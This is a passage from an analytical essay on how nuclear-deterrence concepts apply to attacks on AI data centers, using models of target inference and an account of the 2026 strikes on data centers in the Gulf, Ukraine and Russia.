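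| Inference site | Answers requests from analysts, planners and office staff | Chatbots, coding tools, AI features in business software | Quickly if there are spare chips elsewhere, perhaps with slower responses |
| General cloud region | Storage, logistics, payroll, other software | Payments, public services, business software | Quickly for customers with a working copy in another region, slowly for the rest |
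| Dedicated military enclave | Classified planning, intelligence and targeting | None directly, though it may share power or cooling with civilian halls | Slowly, unless another approved site is ready |

A single data center often combines these types. Vogt and Kollars note that operators are refitting many conventional data centers with AI chips, so a bank's records and a chatbot may end up in the same building.

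The speeds in the table are rough judgments and depend mostly on preparation. CSIS observes that data can move "relatively seamlessly" while buildings cannot. When Russian missiles threatened Ukraine's command infrastructure, Kyiv moved intelligence and targeting data to the cloud and kept operating, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. A military user that had arranged nothing in advance would find this harder. AFCEA reports that a new order under JWCC takes an average of 45 business days to award, and moving the data takes additional time.

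According to Brookings, developers like to put inference near users because distance delays answers, but they have much more freedom in choosing where to train. They have that freedom only before construction, and a large training cluster may be slow and expensive to replace. Losing a training campus could therefore set a developer back for much longer than the loss of an inference site, from which users might recover within days.

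### Why outsiders can't see the mix

A satellite can photograph a data center's roof, cooling equipment and power lines. The images help analysts estimate how much computing goes on inside but reveal little about its purpose. Many AI chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that OpenAI had split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (including training) and inference. This is the newest published estimate of how a frontier laboratory divides its compute. Research and development had taken a larger share in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training, which it counts entirely as research and development, and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. Both estimates cover whole companies, so a particular building could be doing almost entirely one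 or the other, and neither estimate separates military customers from others.

Experts also disagree about the trend. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", but also a 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the direction unclear. Total capacity is uncertain too, because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the organization often estimates capacity from electricity and spending instead. It estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

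A data center's owner is a poor guide to who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and SpaceX rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. The computing behind a military operation may also take place in a neutral country, as UNIDIR points out.

Much of the remaining information is secret. Officials gave Perez the total value of JWCC orders but not the number of orders for each service. Even the use of a well-known product can be hard to confirm. Michael said in September that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, but in early October several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Some described its use through Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reported their account alongside the Pentagon's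 statement that all use had now ended. If well-connected reporters can't determine which model the Pentagon was using, a foreign government would probably need very good intelligence to know which building was running it.

The military appears to be a small customer overall, judging by the available spending figures. The $3.9 billion in JWCC orders accumulated over about three years, while Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The comparison is crude because JWCC covers ordinary storage and software as well as AI, and leaves out other military and intelligence contracts.

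Even if the military share of all data center work is small, it could be large at some sites, and its military effect could be large too. A few racks that run targeting software could matter more to a war than thousands that run shopping websites. The military share at a particular commercial data center is usually not public. Iranian state media claimed that the AWS facility Iran struck in Bahrain supported US military and intelligence operations. UNIDIR found no public information that could establish whether that facility, or either of the two struck in the Emirates, was doing so.

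## Where does the nuclear distinction fail when the target is compute?

Better intelligence would solve only part of this problem, because a government that knew what every rack in a bombed data center had been running might still not know whether the enemy had attacked its forces or its society. Silos and cities differ in several ways at once, so nuclear strategists rarely had to ask which differences mattered. A data center resembles a silo in some of these ways, a city in others, and neither in a few.

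| | Missile silo | City | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the strike destroys | A missile and its launcher | Homes, workplaces, government offices | Chips, servers, power and cooling equipment, and the services that depend on them |
| Who dies | Few people at the silo, possibly millions downwind | Much of the population | Probably few people on site, plus anyone harmed when services fail |
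| Can the victim still retaliate? | Yes, but with fewer missiles | Yes, if its forces survive | Yes, normally with its whole nuclear force |
| Can the victim repair the loss? | Not during a short war | Buildings over many years, but not the dead | Services often within days, a large training campus perhaps in a year or more |
| Present or future power | Present | Both | Present for inference and cloud services, future for training |
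| What the strike reveals about intent | Probably a military aim | Probably an aim against society | Little by itself |

The entries for silos and cities assume nuclear weapons. Those for data centers assume drones or conventional missiles.

### Large losses, few deaths

Some of the difference in deaths therefore comes from the weapon. A nuclear warhead aimed at a suburban data center would kill the people of the suburb, while a conventional missile aimed at a silo would kill few people. But attackers no longer need nuclear weapons to do serious economic damage by hitting a few valuable sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's scenario for a Soviet attack on American oil refineries involved nuclear missiles and about 5 million deaths. According to CSIS, Iran's strikes in the Gulf this March did moderate damage to data centers but caused extensive disruption, from banking to consumer services.

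In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments put large AI data centers in remote areas, much as the superpowers put missile silos far from cities. This would help protect city residents from an attack on a data center, but a bank's customers would still lose access to their money if the attack destroyed the servers their bank uses.

Economic loss on this scale is far smaller than what nuclear strategists meant by countervalue. McNamara's standard for assured destruction included destroying half of Soviet industry, while this year's spending on compute clusters equals about 2 percent of US GDP. If an enemy destroyed everything this money is buying, the country would suffer a serious recession at worst, unless the failures spread through payments, logistics and the stock market. How far they would spread is the main uncertainty in treating compute as a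 countervalue target.

Losing a data center might also matter more to a government than to its people. In the Small Wars Journal, Speece argued that destroying industry and infrastructure affects an autocrat only to the extent that he needs them to stay in power. On that view, a small data center used to pay the security forces could be a more valuable target than an enormous one used to train chatbots.

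### The missiles are still there

Destroying a commercial data center does not destroy any warheads, bombers or submarines. The victim can still retaliate with all of them, so the strike does not disarm it in the nuclear sense. The strike also gives the victim no reason to launch its missiles quickly for fear of losing them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something ostensibly harmless.

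If a country came to depend on AI for nuclear warning or command, a strike on the computers that processed its radar data could be a step toward a disarming attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expect an adversary's red lines to depend on how integral AI is to its military capabilities. They add that nobody knows what states' red lines on AI are.

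A rival's AI could also threaten a country's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "transparent ocean" in which AI reveals the location of nuclear submarines. A government that believed its rival was close to this might bomb the rival's data centers to protect its ability to retaliate. It would be attacking a counterforce capability, but the data centers would contain no missiles and might serve millions of civilians.

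Specialists disagree about whether AI could reliably expose submarines and mobile launchers. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat most schemes to expose these forces, even those devised by a superintelligent system. Fear of exposure could affect how nuclear powers behave even if he is right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect nuclear powers to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously as their forces become easier to find.

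Compute also differs from missiles in how much of it an attacker has to destroy. In Schelling's arithmetic, a country with 200 missiles can lose half of them and still have the 100 it needs to retaliate. Whatever advantage compute gives a country depends on how much its rival has, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) accordingly measures national power in AI partly by total computing capacity. An attacker can therefore gain by destroying only part of a rival's compute.

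Suppose one country has 60 units of compute and its rival has 40. If the rival destroys 30 of the 60, the first country keeps half its compute but goes from having 50% more than its rival to having 25% less. A limited strike can change which country is ahead without coming close to eliminating the victim's AI. This example leaves out software, which is easier to save because anyone who has kept a copy of a trained model can run it on other chips.

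Eliminating a large country's AI would take a far larger attack than a limited strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attack of that size would look like general war, whatever its purpose. If the essay is right, an attacker has to choose between a strike small enough to look limited and one large enough to end its rival's program.

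### What the victim can rebuild

The table suggests that customers with a working copy elsewhere can recover quickly. Herzinger (2026), in *Gathering Clouds*, calls for "digital strategic depth" because distance protects less against long-range drones and missiles than it used to. Spare capacity in other regions is the obvious way to provide that depth.

PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the average cost of building a data center at about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, up from $7.7 million in 2020. At that rate, a 100-megawatt facility costs more than $1 billion, excluding chips and servers. The 7.2-gigawatt site planned for Montana would cost about $77 billion, although the average may be a poor guide to a campus that large.

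Rebuilding time is harder to estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, adding several years. That implies roughly one or two years for a standard building. A damaged site might reopen sooner if its power connection survived.

War could also make rebuilding much slower. The Foreign Policy Research Institute lists transformers, copper cabling, rare earth magnets and fiber optics among the hardware that data centers depend on. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. In a war over Taiwan, a country with the money and land to rebuild might still be unable to get the chips.

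Even a complete rebuild of a training campus may come too late. Suppose an attack stops a company's training for a year, and a foreign competitor develops a much better model in the meantime. Rebuilding would not restore the company's lead. Generous and colleagues think a lead of several months could give a country a massive strategic advantage. Their judgment is about very fast progress, and Emil Michael's remark that the leading company changes every month suggests that many such leads are worth less. But if Generous and colleagues are right about even some leads, an estimate of repair costs would leave out much of what the attacker wanted to destroy.

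### Attacking power before it exists

Clancy and Naugle compare training an AI model to designing and prototyping an aircraft, and running the model to flying the aircraft in daily operations. Attacking an inference site that serves an army would then be like attacking an airfield, while attacking a training campus would be more like bombing a design office before the aircraft had flown.

The design office is neither a counterforce nor a countervalue target in the usual sense. It has not yet given its owner a new weapon, and few people would feel its loss right away. An attacker would destroy it to deny its owner the power it might bring later. Strategists call such an attack preventive, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack, in which the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike.

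Hendrycks and colleagues give precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Saboteurs later used the Stuxnet malware against Iran's uranium enrichment program.

The comparison with enrichment is useful but incomplete. An enrichment plant can also make reactor fuel for civilian use, but Iranians did not rely on it for everyday purchases. Governments also knew roughly what a finished nuclear weapon could do. AI is harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues write that it can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. A government that bombs a training campus would be acting on an even less certain estimate, because the model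 it fears does not exist yet.

Nuclear planners did take future power into account. In his 1974 guidance, Schlesinger told them to target industry so that the Soviet Union and China would recover slowly after a nuclear war. This precedent is the best reason to doubt that compute needs a separate category. But he was planning strikes for after a war had begun, to keep the enemy from regaining power it had lost. A preventive attack on a training campus could start a war, and its purpose would be to keep a rival from gaining power that nobody has ever had.

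It is unclear how likely any government is to do this. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a country would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. Rendall and colleagues also have doubts, partly because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962.

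The idea of striking AI data centers has at least reached the policy debate in Washington. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes such a proposal to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which had recently published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of what CNAS recommended.

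A government that suffered a preventive attack would get little guidance from nuclear strategy. It would have no reason to fire its missiles for fear of losing them, because the attacker had not targeted them. It could try to bargain, but the concession most likely to satisfy the attacker would be giving up advanced AI. A government that expected AI to determine which countries were powerful in ten years would find that very hard to do.

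### The hostage problem

An attacker that wants to coerce its victim has to leave something valuable undamaged. Schelling found this idea in Thucydides. In a passage that the blog Isegoria reprints, King Archidamus of Sparta recommended treating the enemy's land as a hostage and sparing it for as long as possible, because desperation would only make the enemy harder to deal with.

A nuclear attacker could, in principle, destroy an enemy's silos and hold its cities hostage, because the silos and cities were in different places. An attacker can't do the same with a mixed-use data center. Bombing the building to stop the military work would also destroy the civilian services that gave the victim a reason for restraint.

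A simple model shows how this could affect the victim's choice. Let H be the value of the victim's remaining data centers, and let p be the increase in the probability of losing them if it retaliates in kind. Restraint protects an expected value of p × H. Suppose p is 0.5 and the victim would gain 4 units from retaliating, perhaps by weakening the attacker or by showing that attacks on it will bring retaliation.

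| | Value of surviving data centers (H) | Expected value that restraint protects | Gain from retaliating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 5.0 | 4 | Restraint |
| After losing 3 units | 7 | 3.5 | 4 | Retaliation |

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out almost everything else at stake, including the victim's cities. Between two nuclear powers, those cities remain hostages however many data centers are destroyed, and they are worth far more than the data centers. The hostage problem therefore mostly concerns whether the two sides can keep attacks on compute limited. It does not imply that losing a few data centers would make a government indifferent to nuclear war.

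An attacker could also try to preserve the hostages by bombing one data center and sparing the rest. Whether that works depends on what the victim thinks the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a concession on something else, it has good reason to stop once it gets one. If it wants to deny its rival advanced AI, it has a reason to bomb the remaining data centers even if the victim gives in on everything else. The victim's restraint can't protect those data centers if the attacker intends to destroy them anyway, so in the model p falls toward zero, and the surviving sites are then of little use as hostages.

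The two sides may also have very different amounts at stake, which was already a problem for McNamara's no-cities policy. A country with many data centers has more to lose than an enemy with few, and fewer targets to threaten in return. Even if the stakes were equal, the outcome would be hard to predict. Schelling imagined two people who had kidnapped each other's children and concluded that no straightforward analysis could show how the bargaining would end.

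### How much can the victim infer?

All of this makes the attacker's purpose important, and Bayes' rule gives a way to see how much a strike reveals about it. In odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what the victim believed about the attacker's aim before the strike. The likelihood ratio is the probability that an attacker with one aim would choose this target, divided by the probability that an attacker with the other aim would.

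Suppose the victim thinks the attacker has either a limited aim, such as slowing a military operation, or an aim against society. The victim starts at 50 percent for each, so the prior odds are 1. The figures that follow are made up for illustration.

If an attacker with a limited aim would strike a silo with probability 0.9, and an attacker aiming to harm society would do so with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. With even prior odds, the posterior odds are also 4.5, so a strike on a silo raises the victim's belief in a limited aim from 50 percent to 4.5 / 5.5, or 82 percent.

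For a mixed-use data center, suppose the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, since both kinds of attacker have good reasons to hit it. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2. The victim learns almost nothing from the choice of target, because its belief rises only from 50 percent to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55 percent.

A victim that learns so little will mostly go on believing what it already believed:

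| Belief in a limited aim before the strike | After a strike on a silo | After a strike on a data center |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 53 percent | 23 percent |
| 50 percent | 82 percent | 55 percent |
| 80 percent | 95 percent | 83 percent |

If two ministers in the same cabinet start at 20 and 80 percent, a strike on a silo would narrow the gap between them from 60 points to 42. A strike on a data center would leave the gap at 60, and each minister could plausibly claim that the attack was consistent with what he or she had already been saying.

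The example exaggerates how much an attack on a silo would reassure anyone. A government might be confident that the enemy was sparing its cities and still fear that its nuclear forces were about to be destroyed. An attack on a data center is harder to interpret, but the victim normally has longer to think. The ambiguity may therefore be less dangerous than the percentages suggest, at least while nuclear warning and command do not depend on the same data centers.

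The example also assumes that the attacker has one aim. Brookings mentions several reasons to attack data centers, including disrupting an economy, signaling intent and imposing costs. One strike could do all three and also slow an army. The victim would then try to judge how much each aim mattered to the attacker, and whether the attacker would stop after achieving the most important one.

### Site, timing, warning and weapon

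A skeptic can fairly object that any government would judge an attack by more than the type of building hit, including which site the attacker chose, when it struck, whether it gave a warning and what weapon it used. Schelling expected enemies to communicate partly through such choices.

Bayes' rule supports the objection. If the clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the attacker chooses a remote training campus, warns the staff and uses a small weapon. The first choice is twice as likely under a limited aim, and the other two are each 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying these by the original 1.2 gives 1.2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 5.4, which raises the victim's belief in a limited aim from 50 to 84 percent, slightly higher than for the silo.

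The site is probably the most useful of these clues. An attacker that hits a dedicated military facility and leaves a nearby cloud region alone has given up an easy chance to hurt civilians. The victim's government should know better than outsiders what its own armed forces were running in the building, but it has to guess what the attacker believed was there. An attacker with poor intelligence might bomb a payments system because it expected to find targeting software, or might claim afterward that it had expected to. Even a strike on a remote training campus could be an attempt to keep the victim from gaining power in the future, an aim that doesn't fit a simple division into limited and unlimited.

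The timing of a strike can indicate the attacker's intent if it coincides with a specific event. An attack an hour before an air raid suggests that the attacker wanted to interfere with air defense, and an attack on payday suggests that it wanted people to notice. But in an intense war, almost every strike comes shortly before or after some military operation, so the timing may be a coincidence.

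Warnings are ambiguous too. On April 1 this year, according to the newsletter Memorandum, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies as legitimate targets and told employees to evacuate. An attacker that wants to avoid deaths has reason to give such a warning. So does one that wants to frighten companies, investors and customers, because coercion depends on people knowing that more harm may come. If both kinds of attacker are equally likely to give a warning, receiving one should not change the victim's estimate of which kind it faces.

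The choice of weapon is some evidence of how much destruction an attacker was willing to cause, since a single drone does far less damage than a nuclear warhead. But physical damage to a data center is a poor guide to the effect on civilians. In the Gulf, moderate damage caused extensive disruption. An attacker might choose a small weapon to spare nearby homes, or because it was enough to stop a country's card payments.

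The clues are also unlikely to be independent. The same planners choose the site, the hour, the warning and the weapon, and they can adjust all of them to make an attack on society look restrained. If the victim multiplied the ratios as though each clue were separate evidence, it would become too confident. Clues are more reliable when the attacker has to sacrifice something to produce them. An attacker that gives a precise warning may lose surprise, and one that repeatedly spares valuable civilian sites gives up the damage it could have done.

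A pattern over several attacks would therefore be more convincing evidence of the attacker's aim than any single strike. If an attacker hit five isolated military facilities and no commercial cloud regions, the victim would have good evidence of a limited aim, but only after five attacks. Schelling thought that holding cities hostage would work best against an enemy that could follow events clearly and eventually talk to the attacker. Attacks on data centers might destroy some of the computers that the victim's analysts needed to see the pattern.

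## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

Data centers came under repeated attack in two wars in 2026, and the attackers usually gave a reason. Iran hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March. Russia began a sustained campaign against Ukrainian data centers in September, and Ukraine struck five Russian ones in eleven days in October. Most information about motives and damage comes from governments at war or from companies that need to reassure customers, and their accounts often conflict.

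### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon told customers that buildings had been damaged, power had been interrupted and fire suppression systems had caused further water damage, according to Connor Martin in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

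Amazon said the damage in Bahrain came from a drone that struck close to its facility. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they had deliberately attacked the site, which Iranian state media had linked to US military operations. Both accounts could be partly true, because Iran may have aimed at the building and missed. Iran also had a reason to claim a near miss as a success, since the claim would frighten other American companies in the region. Amazon had a reason to blame bad luck, but it had already acknowledged direct hits in the Emirates, so its account of where the drone landed is probably right, though it could not know what Iran was aiming at.

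Iran also described its attacks on data centers and American business interests as a response to US bombing of civilian sites in Iran, according to Gândul's *Iranul vrea să atace cablurile de internet subacvatice și centrele de date*, a Romanian news report. This reason did not depend on what the data centers were used for. Iran thus had a counterforce justification for attacking the Bahrain site and a countervalue one for the attacks as a whole.

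Banks and payment platforms lost digital services, but no military effect has been publicly confirmed. Most of Amazon's customers recovered by restoring backups in other regions or by copying data that was still accessible. In September, about six months after the attacks, Amazon concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" hosted exclusively at two of the facilities, so customers with no copy elsewhere lost their data permanently.

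Data centers in Tehran were reportedly attacked as well. The March strike on the one linked to Bank Sepah had perhaps the clearest effect on an armed force of any attack in the two wars, but it delayed soldiers' wages rather than disabling any weapon.

### Threats against companies, a campus and cables

On April 1, the Revolutionary Guards issued a list of 18 American companies. The list was a much broader threat than the claim that one building in Bahrain supported an army, because it covered every office and data center the companies operate, whatever each one does.

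Iran also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as originally covering ten square miles. Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej*, a Polish report from summer 2025, put its planned capacity at 5 gigawatts and listed OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42 among its backers. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, was already warning then that Iran and its allies could easily reach such sites, and suggested that Congress make American companies building in the region pay $3 billion a year toward defending them.

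In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Emirates were revising their plans for the campus because of the Iranian attacks. If this is right, Iran influenced where a frontier-scale site would be built without hitting it. The strikes on Amazon's data centers had made the threat credible, and insurance in the Gulf had become more expensive. But a project of this size can change for many reasons, and unnamed sources are weak evidence of which mattered most.

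The fighting largely ended with a memorandum of understanding between the United States and Iran in June, although attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz continued. In October Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, warned that data centers and AI facilities across the Gulf could become targets if the war resumed. Gândul reported that the Tasnim news agency published the warning with detailed maps of undersea cables and network hubs.

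Later that month, two Iranian security officials told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans to attack the cables and would try to prevent repairs. One of them said there would be "no more red lines" if Iran were attacked again. The Times of Israel's *Iranian officials* reports their remarks, along with a senior Revolutionary Guards officer's threat against seven major cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz. Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the strait, so cutting those cables would mostly hurt the Gulf states.

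Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that Iran wanted Gulf governments and corporate executives to press President Trump over the risk to their investments. The October threats were closer to deterrence by punishment than the March strikes, because Iran told its enemies what they would lose and how to avoid losing it. Most of the data centers and cables were still intact, so they could serve as hostages. Iran's condition for attacking them was not entirely clear, because one official spoke of any attack on Iran, while the officer who threatened the seven cables spoke of attacks on Iranian infrastructure.

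### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centers

Russian attacks had damaged Ukrainian communications before September 2026. A strike on July 2 hit an important data center in Kyiv and caused problems for several internet providers. But systematic attacks began in September, according to Anatolii Frolenkov, an internet exchange representative quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*.

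On September 23, drones hit several sites in Kyiv, and about 100,000 households in and around the city had internet problems. The next day, an attack destroyed the data center that the hosting company MiroHost used. On September 25, Russia damaged a data center belonging to the telecom company Datagroup, but the company kept its services running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Another company, Cosmonova, lost its data center after two attacks in two days.

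Cosmonova's shutdown interrupted several television channels. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* reports that the public broadcaster Suspilne lost the video players on its website. Armiia TV, a military broadcaster, suspended operations the same day. It is the only military body known to have lost a service in these attacks.

Russia's Defense Ministry usually justified the attacks by saying the site had a military use. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology outlet CNews on a December 2 strike in Dnipro, lists many of the ministry's claims. Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* covers a November attack.

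| When | Site | What the ministry said it was for |
|---|---|---|
| September 23 | New-Telco, Kyiv | Internet traffic of Ukraine's Defense Ministry |
| September 23 | United DC, Kyiv | Communications and data processing for the security services |
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processing intelligence |
| Late September | Omega Telecom, Vodafone and Kyivstar, Kyiv | High-speed internet for the armed forces |
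| Early October | A UkrSibbank data center, Kyiv | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence |
| November | MKM Telecom, place not given | Supporting military logistics and communications |
| December 2 | A data center in Dnipro | Internet for processing intelligence and satellite images |

The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claims about New-Telco and United DC. Some of the ministry's claims may well be true, because a company that carries much of a capital's internet traffic in wartime is likely to carry some for the army. But the same is probably true of almost any large provider, so the claims are of little help in establishing why Russia chose these sites or how much the army depended on them.

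Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, called the data centers critical civilian infrastructure and denied that they were military targets. He said the attacks had disrupted phone alerts about incoming missiles and drones. This is more serious than a failed card payment, because people who miss an alert may not reach a shelter. If they die, a count of casualties at the data center would not include them.

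On September 27 Russia's Defense Ministry joked that the strikes had forced Ukrainian military personnel into a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The ministry presented soldiers as the ones without internet, although households and television viewers had lost service too.

Some observers suspected that the strikes had wider aims. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after setbacks on the battlefield. The Insider's *Россия усилила удары по дата-центрам и объектам связи Украины*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Ukrainian officials and businesspeople feared an attempt to undermine the systems behind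 banks, payments, public services and the army. Their list includes the army alongside civilian services because both use the same networks.

Ukraine was better prepared than the number of damaged sites might suggest. MiroHost's founder said that 90 to 95 percent of its customers used infrastructure outside Ukraine and had no interruption. Frolenkov thought that knocking out the internet nationwide would be extremely difficult, because providers can duplicate equipment and spread it over several places. Many providers could not afford to do so, however. On September 25, after meeting senior military officials, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that the government would better protect data centers.

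### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Two weeks later Ukraine attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine along with taxi, delivery and cloud services. On October 8 drones hit its data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region. They hit another in the Kaluga region on October 9 and a third near Vladimir on October 11. Yandex shut down the Sasovo and Vladimir data centers completely and lost part of its infrastructure in Kaluga. Reports mentioned no injuries at Sasovo or Vladimir.

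The target was uncertain at first. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* notes that the Sasovo facility stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. After that strike alone, an observer could reasonably have thought that Ukraine was targeting the plant. But by October 11, drones had hit three Yandex data centers in three regions, and the plant could no longer plausibly explain the whole series. The repeated strikes made it clear that Ukraine was targeting the data centers, but not what it hoped to achieve by hitting them.

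Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind. "We hit back," he told journalists after the Sasovo strike, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Meduza reported that Russian forces had by then damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies since late September. Russia had attacked this type of target first in the current exchange.

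Other explanations also fit the strikes. *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* (UA.News) cites a Politico report that they were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. It also cites specialists who doubted that they were lawful. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places them in a campaign to weaken Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need. That campaign had been going on for months but had not included data centers before. The Russian attacks may therefore better explain why Ukraine chose data centers in October than why it was attacking large companies at all.

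The outages spread beyond Yandex's own products, and users reported problems with Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon and T-Bank. The Russian outlet Astra, cited in ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026), reported that after the Vladimir strike, people in dozens of Russian cities and in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia could not order taxis or use banking services. Commercial courts also reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

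Yandex had run drills for an accident at one of its six data centers, but it was not ready to lose three in four days. A company that plans only for accidents can treat failures as mostly independent. If each site had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given week, a particular set of three would fail together about once in a million weeks. Those odds don't apply to an attack, because an enemy with enough drones can choose several sites and hit them in the same week.

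By November 10 the company had restored access to about 97 percent of the affected cloud customer data, and the other 3 percent was permanently lost. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that most services were running again, but full repairs could take up to six months. In October, some experts had predicted months or even years of repairs. Services returned sooner than those forecasts might have suggested, but repairs to the buildings and equipment may still take that long.

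The Moscow Times also says that the facilities hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. Ukraine must have destroyed a smaller share than that, because Kaluga lost only part of its infrastructure and some of the other operators reported normal service.

### What Russia's AI developers lost

Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and the third was at one of the other two sites. All three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which US export restrictions make hard for Russia to replace. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and its other leading AI developer, has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers.

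On October 14 drones hit Sberbank's data center in Balakovo, on the Volga. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026) reported a senior executive's statement that all of the bank's services were working normally. This may be very weak evidence about the damage, because the Council on Foreign Relations describes the data center as still under construction, and its planned supercomputer was not due to start work until 2027. If the bank was not yet relying on the site, even a serious hit would not have affected its customers.

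The attack at Balakovo is the one in either war that most resembles the strike on a future training campus that strategists worry about, but the resemblance is loose. Ukraine had justified its campaign as retaliation, and there is no sign that it was trying to keep Russia from overtaking it in AI. The site also stands next to a nuclear power plant, so a stray drone could have caused a far more dangerous incident than the loss of servers.

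Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, said that the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race", but Russia was already behind. Cyprus Mail reports that Yandex and Sberbank trailed the leading American and Chinese developers by up to nine months, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of three to five years. The estimates differ so much that they may measure different things, but Russia was not a contender for the lead under either. The Council therefore expects the strikes on Yandex to hurt Russian AI but have minimal effect on the global race.

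### The strike on VKontakte

Ukraine's fifth target, on October 18, was a data center near St. Petersburg belonging to VK, which runs VKontakte, Russia's counterpart to Facebook. This time Ukraine's military claimed a specific military use. According to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian USF pilots struck VKontakte data centre near St Petersburg*, the military said that VK's resources supported the Kremlin's information policy and met needs of the army, law enforcement and defense industry.

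VK said its services were working normally, but users had started reporting problems shortly after 3 a.m. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) cites the monitoring group NetBlocks, which measured the company's network connectivity at 56 percent of normal. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that made the drones, claimed serious damage to a complex with more than 20,000 servers. Both companies had an obvious interest in their version of events, so NetBlocks's independent measurement is the best evidence of a disruption.

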